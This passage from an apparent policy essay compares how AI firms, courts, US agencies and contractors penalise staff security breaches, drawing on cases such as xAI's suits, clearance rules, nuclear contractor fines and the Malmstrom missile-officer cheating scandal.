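| An engineer takes code home to finish her work | Probably not | She means to benefit her employer |
| Two engineers approve each other's requests unread | Probably not | Neither has taken a secret |
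| A researcher explains a training method to a friend at a rival | Possibly | It depends on what he intended and knew |
| An engineer copies training code to use in a new job at a rival | Probably | She means to benefit the rival at her employer's expense |

Criminal law therefore leaves employers to deal with mistakes and nearly all shortcuts, although laws on classified information can punish some careless handling. Even when a breach is deliberate, prosecutors must decide whether the case is worth bringing, and they may not pursue one researcher who took a few documents.

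### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

A company can sue if prosecutors are too slow or not interested in the case. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, xAI said its routine monitoring had detected the copying of confidential files on 11 August, eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. It also said he had admitted in writing, at a meeting with lawyers present, to taking files and trying to conceal it. Li has denied wrongdoing.

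xAI's complaint said that he had sold about $7 million of the company's shares shortly before leaving. A company can threaten to withhold shares that an employee has yet to earn, but it would need to win in court to get at money already in his bank account. OpenAI once tried to keep a hold on former staff by threatening to cancel even their vested equity, and had to abandon the terms.

On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed an *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. She based the order on the confidentiality agreement Li had signed in February 2024. Judges use such orders to prevent harm early in a case, so Lin did not decide whether Li had stolen anything.

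Li had three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days of examination, and to list everywhere he had kept xAI's confidential information. Until xAI confirmed that all of it had been deleted, he could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. For an AI engineer, that is close to a ban from the profession, although the order was due to expire on 7 October unless the judge or the parties extended it.

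Lin gave Li a chance to object that handing over his devices might incriminate him. She saw no such problem with the limits on his work. A court may therefore be able to restrict a former employee's work for a rival sooner than it can find out what he took.

The order came 22 days after xAI says it detected the copying and two weeks after Li's planned start date. That is fast for a court, but an employee can explain a secret to new colleagues in an afternoon, and no judge can make them forget it. Li apparently never joined OpenAI, since a February 2026 report described him as an engineer who had "intended to join" it. If the suit was the reason, it hurt him more than anything xAI could have done without a court.

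xAI had much less success against the company that wanted to hire him. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported that xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 over a "hiring spree" of at least eight employees. xAI said that OpenAI had used generous pay to entice two of its engineers, including Li, to steal source code.

Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a revised version. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed the revised version on 15 June, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), and xAI cannot refile it.

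According to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*, Lin held that asking candidates about their previous work does not amount to inducing them to reveal trade secrets. Lin also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any. The report gives no outcome for the separate suit against Li.

The ruling protects ordinary job interviews, in which employers need to ask about a candidate's previous work. But it also means a rival takes little legal risk by hiring people who know a competitor's secrets, provided it doesn't encourage them to bring those secrets with them. It is also hard to prove that the rival later used a secret, because people can rarely tell from a finished model whose idea made it cheaper to train. The law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses this problem in *The Black Box Problem in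 AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Most of the legal risk therefore stays with the person who changed jobs.

### Barret Zoph's return to OpenAI

Barret Zoph was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up led by Mira Murati, who had held the same post at OpenAI. On 12 January 2026 he and two colleagues told her they were considering leaving. She dismissed him two days later. Within hours all three had signed offers to rejoin OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*.

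According to Gizmodo, unnamed people close to Thinking Machines told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with the company's competitors. The allegation is unproven and comes from one side of a bitter dispute. In a message to staff, Murati cited problems with trust and with Zoph's performance and conduct.

Zoph told the Journal that Thinking Machines dismissed him only after learning he would leave. He said it had never given him unethical conduct as a reason, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, responded in a memo to the claim that Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical reasons": "We do not share these concerns." *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes the memo from Bloomberg's reporting.

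The technology writer M.G. Siegler suggested that even Zoph telling OpenAI he was willing to leave could have been framed as sharing confidential information. If that was all Zoph did, the complaint was about job-hunting and had little to do with security. Simo's memo doesn't show whether OpenAI investigated the allegation and found nothing in it, or was too eager to hire him to investigate closely.

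Barret Zoph left OpenAI again after only five months. TIC's en la Web's *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026), citing The Verge, reported in June that he had left with no official reason given. CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* reported that he announced in August that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research.

Two leading developers hired Zoph within eight months of the allegation. That is fair, since nobody has shown that Zoph did anything wrong. But the same thing might happen when a company has solid evidence against a former employee, because a rival would again hear two conflicting accounts and have a strong reason to believe the recruit.

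### What a rival's offer does to a penalty

The loss in the deterrence formula is whatever a person's next job doesn't replace, so a rival's job offer can reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer dismisses an engineer for a breach when she earns $1 million a year and has $2 million in unvested shares. She loses $2.5 million if she needs six months to find similar work and her new employer doesn't replace the shares, but only about $220,000 if a rival hires her after a week and replaces 90% of them.

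Suppose also that she has a 20% chance of being caught and that the company dismisses half of those it catches. The expected cost of the breach then falls from $250,000 to $22,000, so it would no longer deter her if she could gain $100,000 by taking a secret with her.

Rival job offers can quickly make up for lost shares. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have given AI researchers large stock packages that the researchers can cash out early, sometimes within months. A former OpenAI researcher told them that people at Thinking Machines were getting "insane packages" to return.

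Rivals have some reason to be careful, since a person who took files from one employer may do so again. But the former employer is often the only one that knows what happened, and it risks a defamation suit if it warns others. Developers could agree to tell each other about staff they have dismissed for deliberate breaches. Given Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI, I would worry about this arrangement being used against critics, so it would at least need an independent body to check each finding and hear appeals.

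### What California leaves to employers

The simplest way to stop a rival from immediately hiring a departing employee would be a non-compete agreement, in which the employee promises not to work for competitors for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, treats nearly all of these agreements as void. The main exception is for people who sell a business. The ban lets workers leave bad employers and take their skills with them, but it also means a developer there cannot stop a departing researcher from joining a competitor simply because of what she knows.

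Employers can still use confidentiality agreements, which continue to bind people after they leave. They can also sue under trade-secret law for damages and for court orders to return information or stop using it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a judge to put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because the person knows a secret. xAI could point to files as evidence, but a company would have a much weaker case against a researcher who took only what she remembered, even if that included its best training method.

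That makes exit checks important. A company can close a departing employee's accounts, collect their devices, review their recent downloads, and ask them to sign a statement that they have kept nothing. Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI describes how such checks might fail. Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit?* reports Apple's claim that an engineer who moved to OpenAI kept his work laptop, found that a bug still let him into Apple's systems, and downloaded dozens of confidential files.

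Apple also alleges that OpenAI circulated an internal Apple document about exit procedures and advised recruits on how to avoid extra scrutiny, according to Anadolu's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?*. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. No court had ruled on any of these claims when Anadolu reported on the suit.

Exit checks also have to cover a long enough period. Ding's main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he left Google, so a review of his last 90 days would have missed the whole series.

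### Garden leave in the United Kingdom

Employers in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, can also put an employee who has resigned on garden leave. The employee stays on the payroll for the notice period but stops working and loses access to the company's systems. Because they are still employed, they cannot start work for a competitor. The employer normally needs a contract clause that allows this, and a court will enforce garden leave only for a reasonable period. UK courts can also enforce a non-compete clause after the job ends, if it goes no further than the employer needs to protect its legitimate interests.

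The delay makes what the person knows less valuable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, estimates that better methods halve the computing power language models need about every eight months. At that pace, a six-month-old method needs about 1.7 times as much computing power as the latest one. Six months of paid leave for an engineer on $1 million a year would cost the company $500,000, which may be worth paying only if the engineer knows its best methods.

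Garden leave applies to honest leavers and pays them in full, so it is not a sanction. Dismissing someone on the spot for a serious breach rules it out, because the employment ends that day and no notice period remains. Unless the contract has an enforceable non-compete clause, the person can join a rival the next day. A company that suspects theft may do better to suspend the employee's access and keep paying them while it investigates.

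The leave also begins only when somebody gives notice, so people who plan to take files can copy them first. Ding made his first upload about 19 months before he left. By xAI's account, Li had already accepted OpenAI's offer when he copied the files, but xAI did not yet know he was leaving.

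## How the US clearance system penalises officers and contractors

A US security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information. Somebody who loses one cannot do classified work for any agency or contractor. By contrast, an AI engineer who loses her job over a security breach can often start at a rival within days, because the rival decides for itself whether to trust her.

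### How people get, keep and lose a clearance

An agency or a cleared company must sponsor each applicant for a clearance, and the applicant's job must require access. The applicant completes the SF-86, a long questionnaire that the SL5 draft uses as the model for its private version. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt and drug use. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the guidelines apply to every executive agency that makes clearance decisions.

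Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Automated checks look for new arrests and financial trouble, and clearance holders must report certain events themselves. The Foreign Service Journal's *New Contact Reporting Requirements* (2022) describes how these government-wide reporting duties took effect at the State Department in January 2022. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*, contractors must also report adverse information about their cleared employees, though not rumour or innuendo.

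A contractor's duty to report on an employee continues after the employee leaves, and the contractor is not liable for defamation over reports the rules require. An AI developer that dismisses someone for theft has no such duty or protection.

An agency can suspend access as soon as a report raises concerns, before anyone has established what happened. Federal employees may then go months without pay if their job requires the clearance. Revocation takes longer. The agency sends a statement of reasons, the person replies, and a contractor's employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. In one case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2017), the employee waited 13 months, from the statement of reasons in July 2016 to the decision in August 2017, to learn that they would keep their clearance.

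The courts offer little help to people who lose a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to one. A federal employee who is dismissed after losing a clearance can appeal, but the appeals board cannot reconsider whether the agency was right to revoke it. A revocation can also lead to further penalties. The State Department (2003) listed revocation, alongside the security breach itself, as a ground for disciplining members of the Foreign Service.

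Agencies share clearance records, so a person who loses a clearance cannot simply move to another employer in the sector and start again. Suppose a defence engineer earns $180,000 a year and could earn $130,000 in a job that needs no clearance. Losing her clearance would cost her $50,000 a year, or $500,000 over a decade. But if an AI developer would pay her $1 million for uncleared work, losing it would cost her nothing in pay.

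### Guideline K and honest mistakes

Guideline K covers the handling of protected information. Its text, copied in the forum post *Handling Protected Information*, applies to both deliberate and negligent failures to follow the rules, such as disclosing protected information to unauthorised people at a conference or storing documents in an unauthorised place. It also covers company secrets, according to ClearanceJobs' *Handling Classified National Security Information* (2011, since updated), so a cleared engineer who leaked her employer's unclassified code could lose her clearance.

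A law firm's article, *Security Clearance Concerns and Handling Protected Information* (2019), explains that adjudicators can take mitigating conditions into account. Guideline K has four:

- The breach happened long ago, rarely, or in unusual circumstances, and is unlikely to recur.
- The person responded well to counselling or retraining and now takes security seriously.
- Poor training or unclear instructions caused the breach.
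- The breach was inadvertent, someone reported it promptly, there is no evidence of compromise, and it does not suggest a pattern.

The last condition rewards reporting, but only for some people. The employee who typed his password into a fake login page meets it if he reports the mistake within a minute and nobody has used the password. If an attacker has already used the password, there is evidence of compromise, and he fails the condition despite behaving in exactly the same way. He could still argue that it was a rare event. An engineer who knowingly took documents home cannot use the condition, however promptly she confesses, because her breach was not inadvertent.

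Few contested cases involve Guideline K. ClearanceJobs counted three among about 462 initial decisions that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals posted for 2021. Henderson (2019) found 14 among roughly 1,200 posted for January to November 2010. All 14 also involved concerns about personal conduct, and more than 64% ended in denial or revocation. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate the odds of losing a case, and the decisions leave out people who resigned or whose employers dealt with the breach more quietly. These figures suggest that few mishandling cases reach a judge and that the ones that do are usually serious.

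### How the State Department counts incidents

For most breaches, then, the employer's own discipline matters more than revocation. The State Department's *Security Incident Program* (2025), chapter 12 FAM 550 of its manual, is a detailed example. It divides breaches into infractions and violations.

A breach involving classified information is a violation if it could reasonably lead to an unauthorised disclosure. Otherwise, it is an infraction. The Foreign Service Journal (2005), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, gives an example of each. Leaving a safe unlocked in an area approved for classified storage is an infraction. Sending a classified document through an unclassified fax machine is a violation, because someone could intercept it.

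On unclassified systems, whether a breach is an infraction or a more serious violation depends largely on whether it causes harm. Sharing a password, for example, is an infraction if nothing happens and a violation if it damages a system. Oddly, this can rank a mistake as more serious than deliberate snooping. An employee who unknowingly downloads malware commits a violation if the malware does harm, while one who tries to learn a colleague's password by watching him type commits only an infraction. Harm is easier to establish than motive, but grading breaches by harm punishes people for bad luck.

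The department is also stricter with people who have more access. Writing down a password and leaving it in a desk is an infraction for an ordinary user but a violation for a system administrator.

The number of incidents in a moving five-year window determines what happens next:

| Incident within five years | If it is an infraction | If it is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Warning letter, signed reply and remedial instruction | Referral for discipline and clearance review |
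| Second | Letter describing what will follow another incident, signed reply and a further briefing | Referral for discipline and clearance review |
| Third or later | Referral for discipline and clearance review | Referral for discipline and clearance review |

Earlier violations also count towards an employee's third incident. In a referral, the State Department sends the person's complete incident history to its human resources bureau and to the office that handles clearances. That office can write a letter, review the clearance, suspend it or revoke it.

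Much of this enforcement depends on guards who look for breaches. Marines and other cleared security staff routinely inspect offices, and employees may not lock their desks after hours unless the inspectors have a master key. An unlocked safe at an embassy is therefore much more likely to be discovered than an AI engineer copying a file to her laptop.

### Three incidents in one career

Suppose a diplomat called Nora leaves a safe unlocked in a secure part of her embassy in March 2027. A Marine finds it that night. The embassy's security officer investigates and gives her a form where she can explain what happened. She has three working days to return it, and writes that a visiting delegation arrived early. Her supervisor signs the form, and a division in Washington decides whether the incident was valid and whether she was to blame.

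The division could find that there was no incident, or that there was one but Nora was not culpable. It could also hold her supervisor responsible if, for example, the embassy's normal procedures had broken down and he had done nothing about it. In this case it finds that Nora committed an infraction. She has ten working days to appeal, and the director of the office above the division would make the final decision. She accepts the finding, signs the reply and attends the instruction.

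In June 2029 she leaves a classified paper in a desk drawer, again in a secure area. This is her second infraction, and this time the letter states the consequences of a third.

In November 2031 she goes home and forgets to remove a classified hard drive from her computer. The division treats it as an infraction because the room was locked and guarded, but it is her third in less than five years, so her case goes to human resources and the clearance office. If she had forgotten the drive in April 2032 instead, her first infraction would no longer have counted and she would have received another letter.

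The penalty is harder to predict than the referral. The Foreign Service Journal (2016) reported that failing to lock or alarm a door could lead to a disciplinary proposal, normally for a letter of reprimand, so Nora might expect something similar. The clearance office might only write to her, but it could also suspend the clearance she needs for almost all her work.

The department can also cut short an employee's assignment or refuse a future one because of their security history. If Nora competes in summer 2032 for promotion to FS-01, the highest grade below the senior ranks, the promotion board will receive a report of her incidents over the previous five years, including the paper and the hard drive. Even a single infraction would have appeared in that report, so incidents can hurt an officer's chances of promotion well before the third one. Foreign Service officers who go too long without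 a promotion have to leave, so a delay can end a career.

It is uncertain how much the reports hurt officers' chances of promotion. The Foreign Service Journal said in 2005 that the correlation between security violations and failure to win promotion had become "quite evident", but it gave no figures. Officers who leave safes open may also be careless in ways that promotion boards would have noticed anyway.

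There is better evidence that the department used its disciplinary powers. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *If a Discipline Letter Comes, Call AFSA* (2004), the department proposed discipline for 205 employees in 2003, 133 of them (65%) for accumulated security infractions. Some of these proposals may not have led to discipline.

In the 2005 account, employees faced a proposed reprimand after three infractions in three years. A generation earlier, an officer would have written an explanation and had a few words with a supervisor. The article said the tougher penalties might make people more careful, but that officers now fought even the most obvious violation "tooth and nail", since it was easier to defeat the first or second than to avoid the third. The association represents officers in these disputes, so it would naturally notice the ones who fight. Still, it is predictable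 that people will contest a warning letter that is harmless by itself when it counts towards a later penalty.

### The scale that contractors must apply

Private companies with access to classified information must discipline their own staff under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal regulation that governs the industrial security programme. A contractor must set up and apply a graduated scale of administrative and disciplinary actions. It must also keep track of cleared employees who break the rules, so that it can spot a pattern of carelessness or a possible insider threat.

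The company then has to tell the government what it did. When it can identify the person responsible for a violation, its final report must include any action it took against them. The report must also indicate whether the person:

- deliberately disregarded the requirements;
- was negligent in handling classified material; or
- made an unintended error that fits a recent or recurring pattern of carelessness or poor judgement.

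If classified information may have been lost or exposed, the report also gives the person's full name, social security number and record of earlier incidents.

These rules go much further than PS-8, the general federal standard, but they still leave the penalties to the employer. The University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) has published a penalty scale that grades breaches by fault, whereas the State Department mostly looks at danger and harm. UAH defines an infraction as an incident without deliberate disregard or gross negligence. After a first infraction, the facility security officer counsels the employee and files a report with the Defense Department's security agency. After a second, the officer also tells the employee's manager. UAH treats a third within 12 months as a violation.

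Nora's infractions were more than two years apart, so at UAH they would not have added up to a violation, though a supervisor looking for a pattern might still have noticed one. A longer window would catch people who are careless every year or two, but it would also penalise occasional lapses that a shorter one would let pass. The right length isn't obvious, because it depends on how often a competent person makes the same mistake.

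UAH's mildest response is a conversation, but even then the government gets a report. An employee could reasonably worry that three such reports would look bad at his next clearance review. A private AI company can be more forgiving because it can counsel someone without telling anybody else.

### Fines on nuclear contractors

The Energy Department can also fine the companies that run its nuclear laboratories. *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (10 CFR Part 824, 2005) sets the maximum at $187,668 per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. The department cannot fine individual employees, and its fines on certain laboratory operators cannot exceed the fees it paid them in the same year.

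The starting penalty is the maximum for the most serious violations, half the maximum for those that show significant carelessness, and a tenth for lesser ones. The department can take off up to half of the starting amount if the contractor itself finds and promptly reports the violation. It can also add or subtract up to half of the starting amount depending on how well the contractor fixes the problem.

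Suppose a contractor leaves classified files on an unapproved server for ten days. If the department places this in the middle category, the starting fine is $938,340. The company could owe nothing if it found the files itself, reported them at once and fixed the cause thoroughly. It could owe $1,407,510 if it left the department to find them and then did the bare minimum. Honesty and a thorough fix could therefore save the company up to $1.4 million, whereas the employee with the stolen password in the earlier example lost $8,000 by being honest.

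The policy also gives managers reasons to pay attention. A violation may count as more serious if a senior manager was involved, but managers' lack of involvement does not count in the company's favour, because that would encourage them to ignore security problems. A lack of funding is no excuse either. By comparison, Microsoft's executives could postpone retiring an old signing key without any rule penalising the delay itself.

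The best-known case began in October 2006, when police found classified documents from the Los Alamos laboratory in the home of Jessica Quintana, who had worked at the laboratory for a subcontractor. She said she had taken work home to catch up. In July 2007 the Energy Department proposed fines over her breach of $3 million for the University of California, which had run the laboratory until the previous year, and $300,000 for the company that replaced it.

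Many cases end with lighter consequences. The Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2025) concerned unauthorised items brought into security areas at the Livermore laboratory. The department uses such letters when it decides against a formal notice of violation, and they carry no fine. A month later, the department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) opened a potentially more serious case about classified information on unapproved computer systems in Santa Barbara.

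The fines may not last. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would make Part 824 expire after a year unless the department extended it. Some of the rules on protecting classified information would last five years, so they could remain in force after the fines for breaking them expire. The department planned to put the change into effect on 13 July 2026 but said it would withdraw it if it received significant objections. It is unclear whether the change took effect. On 15 July, the government's unofficial online edition of the regulations showed no expiry date for Part 824 but noted recent changes to it.

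### When mishandling is a crime

Quintana pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Unlike trade-secret law, the law on classified documents did not require prosecutors to show that she meant to benefit anyone other than her employer.

| Law | Conduct it covers | Maximum confinement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Knowingly removing classified documents without authority, intending to keep them in an unauthorised place | 5 years |
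| 18 U.S.C. 793 | Disclosing or keeping defence information without authority, or losing it through gross negligence | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years |
| Article 92, military law | Violating a lawful general order or regulation | 2 years |

In 2018, after Quintana's case, Congress raised the maximum sentence under the first of these laws from one year to five. Prosecutors almost never use the gross negligence provision. James Comey, then FBI director, told Congress in 2016 that he knew of one such case in 99 years. In practice, a civilian is very unlikely to go to prison for an honest mistake.

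Military personnel have less room for error. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, ignorance of a general order is no defence, and a conviction can bring a dishonourable discharge. Commanders can punish minor offences without a trial, for example with extra duties or a loss of pay or rank. Civilian employers have few equally quick penalties between a reprimand and dismissal.

AI developers' code and model weights are not normally classified, so these laws would rarely apply to their staff. The laws could, however, apply to staff who work on classified government projects.

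### Whether senior officials get off lightly

David Petraeus, a retired general who became director of the CIA, gave notebooks containing highly classified information to his biographer and then lied to the FBI about it. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of mishandling classified material, under the same law as Quintana. He received two years of probation and a $100,000 fine.

Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, discussed one classified report on North Korea with a journalist. He pleaded guilty to a felony and received 13 months in prison. After Petraeus pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, Kim's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, complained to the Justice Department of a double standard. He wrote that prosecutors had refused to let Kim plead to the same charge, largely because Kim had lied to the FBI.

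The government had some answers. Eric Holder, attorney general at the time of the Petraeus plea, later said that unusual features of the case would have made a felony conviction very hard to obtain. Kim's information also appeared in a news story, whereas prosecutors accepted that none of the classified material in Petraeus's notebooks appeared in the biography.

Comey gave a more general defence in July 2016, when he recommended no charges against Hillary Clinton, the former secretary of state, over classified emails on a private server. He said that earlier prosecutions had involved some combination of wilful mishandling, vast quantities of material, disloyalty and obstruction. He added that others who did what she had done might still face security or administrative sanctions. His account reasonably explains why carelessness seldom leads to prosecution, but it explains Petraeus's treatment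 less well, because Petraeus acted knowingly and lied to investigators.

A few famous cases cannot establish how often rank helps. Senior people can afford better lawyers, and trying them may require the government to reveal more secrets, so they could get better deals even from prosecutors who treat everyone alike. A proper comparison would match officials of different ranks who did similar things, and would include those whom prosecutors never charged. Administrative penalties also work badly against people at the top. Suspending a clearance could end Nora's career but would do very little harm to a former secretary of state.

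Some written rules are stricter with senior people. The Energy Department may treat a violation as more serious if a senior manager was involved. The State Department includes a nominee's entire history of security incidents in background reports for presidential appointments, whereas an ordinary promotion board sees only five years of it. AI companies could similarly give their boards an executive's complete security record before a promotion. Staff are unlikely to put much faith in the disciplinary policy if they see a chief scientist keep privileges after a violation that would get an engineer fired.

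### The British framework for industry

The United Kingdom gives its contractors much more discretion over discipline. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* applies to companies that sponsor staff for national security vetting, mainly defence contractors. Its disciplinary chapter requires a company to investigate security incidents, find the root cause, and impose proportionate sanctions where appropriate. One stated purpose of the sanctions is to deter others from repeating the behaviour.

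The chapter has no fixed scale of penalties and no set period for counting incidents. A British company could give one employee a warning and dismiss another for what looks like the same breach, if it could show that both responses were proportionate. This lets the company consider an illness or an impossible deadline, but employees will find the penalty harder to predict than Nora did.

The Industry Security Assurance Centre also wants disciplinary policy to be part of the company's welfare and security policies. A manager who learns that an employee is in debt or going through a divorce should consider support as well as risk. Incidents that bear on someone's suitability go to the national vetting authority, so the employer still doesn't make the final decision on the clearance.

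The company itself has an incentive to comply because it could lose its ability to sponsor clearances, which it needs in order to put vetted staff on government contracts. The centre carries out a full assessment every three years and a smaller review every year. Losing the ability to sponsor clearances could cost a defence contractor far more than an American fine, but revoking it is so drastic that officials might hesitate to do so over a few badly handled incidents.

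## Three failures in US military and intelligence units

Staff in US military and intelligence units can lose their clearance, lose their rank or go to prison over a security breach, but everyday incentives at work can still discourage them from following the rules. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nuclear missile officers shared test answers for two years. At an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, supervisors saw an airman looking at intelligence he did not need but did not report everything they had seen. A CIA unit that built hacking tools protected them so loosely that an employee stole a vast amount of data, and the agency learned of the theft a year later from WikiLeaks.

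Official investigators examined each case, so the public record is unusually good. But these units are well known because they failed. Suppose 50 units demand perfect test scores and two of them have cheating scandals. Anyone who studies only those two will find that pressure for perfection preceded cheating both times, although the other 48 units had the same pressure and no scandal. Some of the 48 may have hidden their cheating better. The three cases can explain how a penalty backfires but not how often, and they provide no evidence about organisations where penalties worked.

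### Why missile officers wanted perfect scores

The officers at Malmstrom were responsible for launching intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) if the president ordered it. They took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions, and needed 90% to pass. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), commanders sometimes decided promotions on the scores alone. Officers therefore felt they had to score 100% every time.

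A perfect record is much harder to achieve than it sounds. An officer who answers each question correctly 99% of the time will pass practically every test, but she has only a 74% chance of a perfect score on any one test and about a 40% chance of three in a month. Over a year she should expect to get about 11 questions wrong, and she has roughly a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting none wrong. A perfect record was therefore better evidence of help than of skill, and each officer who cheated made the honest ones look worse.

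Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. He also described a "marked fear of failure". Officers believed that any error would attract attention from senior commanders, delay their promotion and perhaps end their career, so they avoided identifying and working on their own weaknesses. An officer who did not understand a procedure had good reason to hide it, even though the tests were supposed to reveal such gaps.

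The investigators also criticised leaders for pressing for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Report links Air Force cheating to flawed leadership* (2014). Some officers may have thought of sending an answer as looking after a colleague. The rules clearly forbade cheating, but leaders signalled daily that a score of 97% was too low and that a little help was acceptable.

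### Who cheated and who paid for it

Air Force investigators discovered the cheating by accident. While looking into possible drug use by several officers, they found test material on the phones of three officers from Malmstrom. Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* gave the first official count of 34 officers implicated. That number grew to 92 within weeks and eventually to 100, at a base with roughly 200 missile officers. Four officers were at the centre of the ring. Messages suggested that the cheating ran from as early as November 2011 until November 2013.

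One text message included a photograph of a classified answer, so at least some of the cheating was also a security breach. Eight officers remained under separate investigation for mishandling classified information.

The commander's investigation reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

| What the officer did | Number |
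|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for information but did not get it | 3 |

Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that the outcome could have been very different if one person had spoken up. That is true, but 74 of the 79 would also have had to report themselves. Even an officer who received an answer he had not asked for would, if he did not report it at once, later have to explain why he had waited, and that became harder each month. The other five could have reported the ring without admitting that they had sent, received or asked for anything, but they would still have exposed many of the people they worked with.

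An amnesty might have helped. If the Air Force had promised that the first officer to report cheating would receive at most a letter of counselling, every member of the ring would have had a reason to come forward before the others. The offer would have needed to exclude whoever organised the cheating, because a ringleader could otherwise have used it to escape punishment.

Penalties for the 79 could range from a letter of counselling to a court-martial. The Air Force also removed nine commanders and senior staff at Malmstrom, including the head of the operations group and four squadron commanders. None had taken part in the cheating, but they received letters of admonishment or reprimand and moved to staff posts. Colonel Robert Stanley, who commanded the wing, resigned and retired. Investigators found fault far up the chain of command, but nobody outside the wing was punished, according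 to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

While the officers suspected of cheating were off duty, their innocent colleagues had to cover ten shifts a month instead of eight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*. Officers who had kept quiet about the cheating may have foreseen this extra work.

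Wilson said the nine leaders lost their posts because they should have known what their crews were doing. That is a reasonable standard of leadership, but it gives the officers who replaced them less reason to look for cheating, since they will lose their own jobs if it comes to light. That would change if the Air Force promised them the kind of leniency that the Energy Department gives contractors who report themselves.

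Reporters also noticed a tension between Wilson's blaming micromanagement for the culture of perfection and his removing leaders for knowing too little about their squadrons. He answered that a commander can know what is happening without directing everyone's actions. The distinction makes sense, but a nervous new commander might easily respond to the dismissals by inspecting everything, repeating the micromanagement that led to the original problem.

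### What the Air Force changed

The most direct remedy was to stop recording scores and grade officers only as pass or fail, with the pass mark still at 90%. Wilson also planned to copy the Air Force's pilot evaluations. Over a 17-month cycle, each officer would take an open-book and a closed-book test, handle emergencies in a simulator, and do the real job under observation.

At the time of the briefing, in March 2014, the Air Force was still studying incentives. Airmen had suggested everything from a badge for skilled technicians to extra pay. Later that year it introduced extra pay of up to $300 a month for nuclear missile work. It also changed assignments so that officers would typically spend three years on a crew at one missile base, then three at another as instructors, evaluators or junior leaders. This dealt with the shortage Wilson had described of experienced officers between the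 squadron commanders and the crews. A lieutenant unsure about a procedure is more likely to ask a captain who did the job last year than a commander who decides his promotion.

Pass/fail scoring removes nearly all the benefit of cheating for a strong officer, since someone who gets 99% of questions right would pass more than 99.9% of her tests without help. A weaker officer who gets 92% right would fail about one test in five, so he still has a good reason to cheat. Fewer people would cheat under the new system, but those who did would tend to be the people who most needed to learn the material. The simulator and the field observation are therefore important, because nobody can text an officer the answer while an evaluator is watching.

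Extra pay is a weaker remedy for cheating. An officer receives it whether or not he cheats, so it deters cheating only by giving him more to lose if caught. The pay may have helped with morale and recruitment, which were also problems. James had found spotty morale at every missile base she visited.

The reforms did at least draw on what crews said. Besides the commander's investigation, teams visited all three missile wings, interviewed 835 airmen and surveyed another 1,800 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015). Wilson received nearly 400 proposed actions.

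### Whether the reforms worked

There is little public evidence on whether cheating fell, and the Air Force gave up one of the simplest ways to check when commanders stopped recording scores. If cheating had stopped, average scores should have dipped slightly, because honest officers sometimes get questions wrong. Commanders could instead compare written results with unannounced simulator exercises. An officer who passes every written test but cannot explain the same procedures in the simulator is either nervous during the exercise or getting help on the tests.

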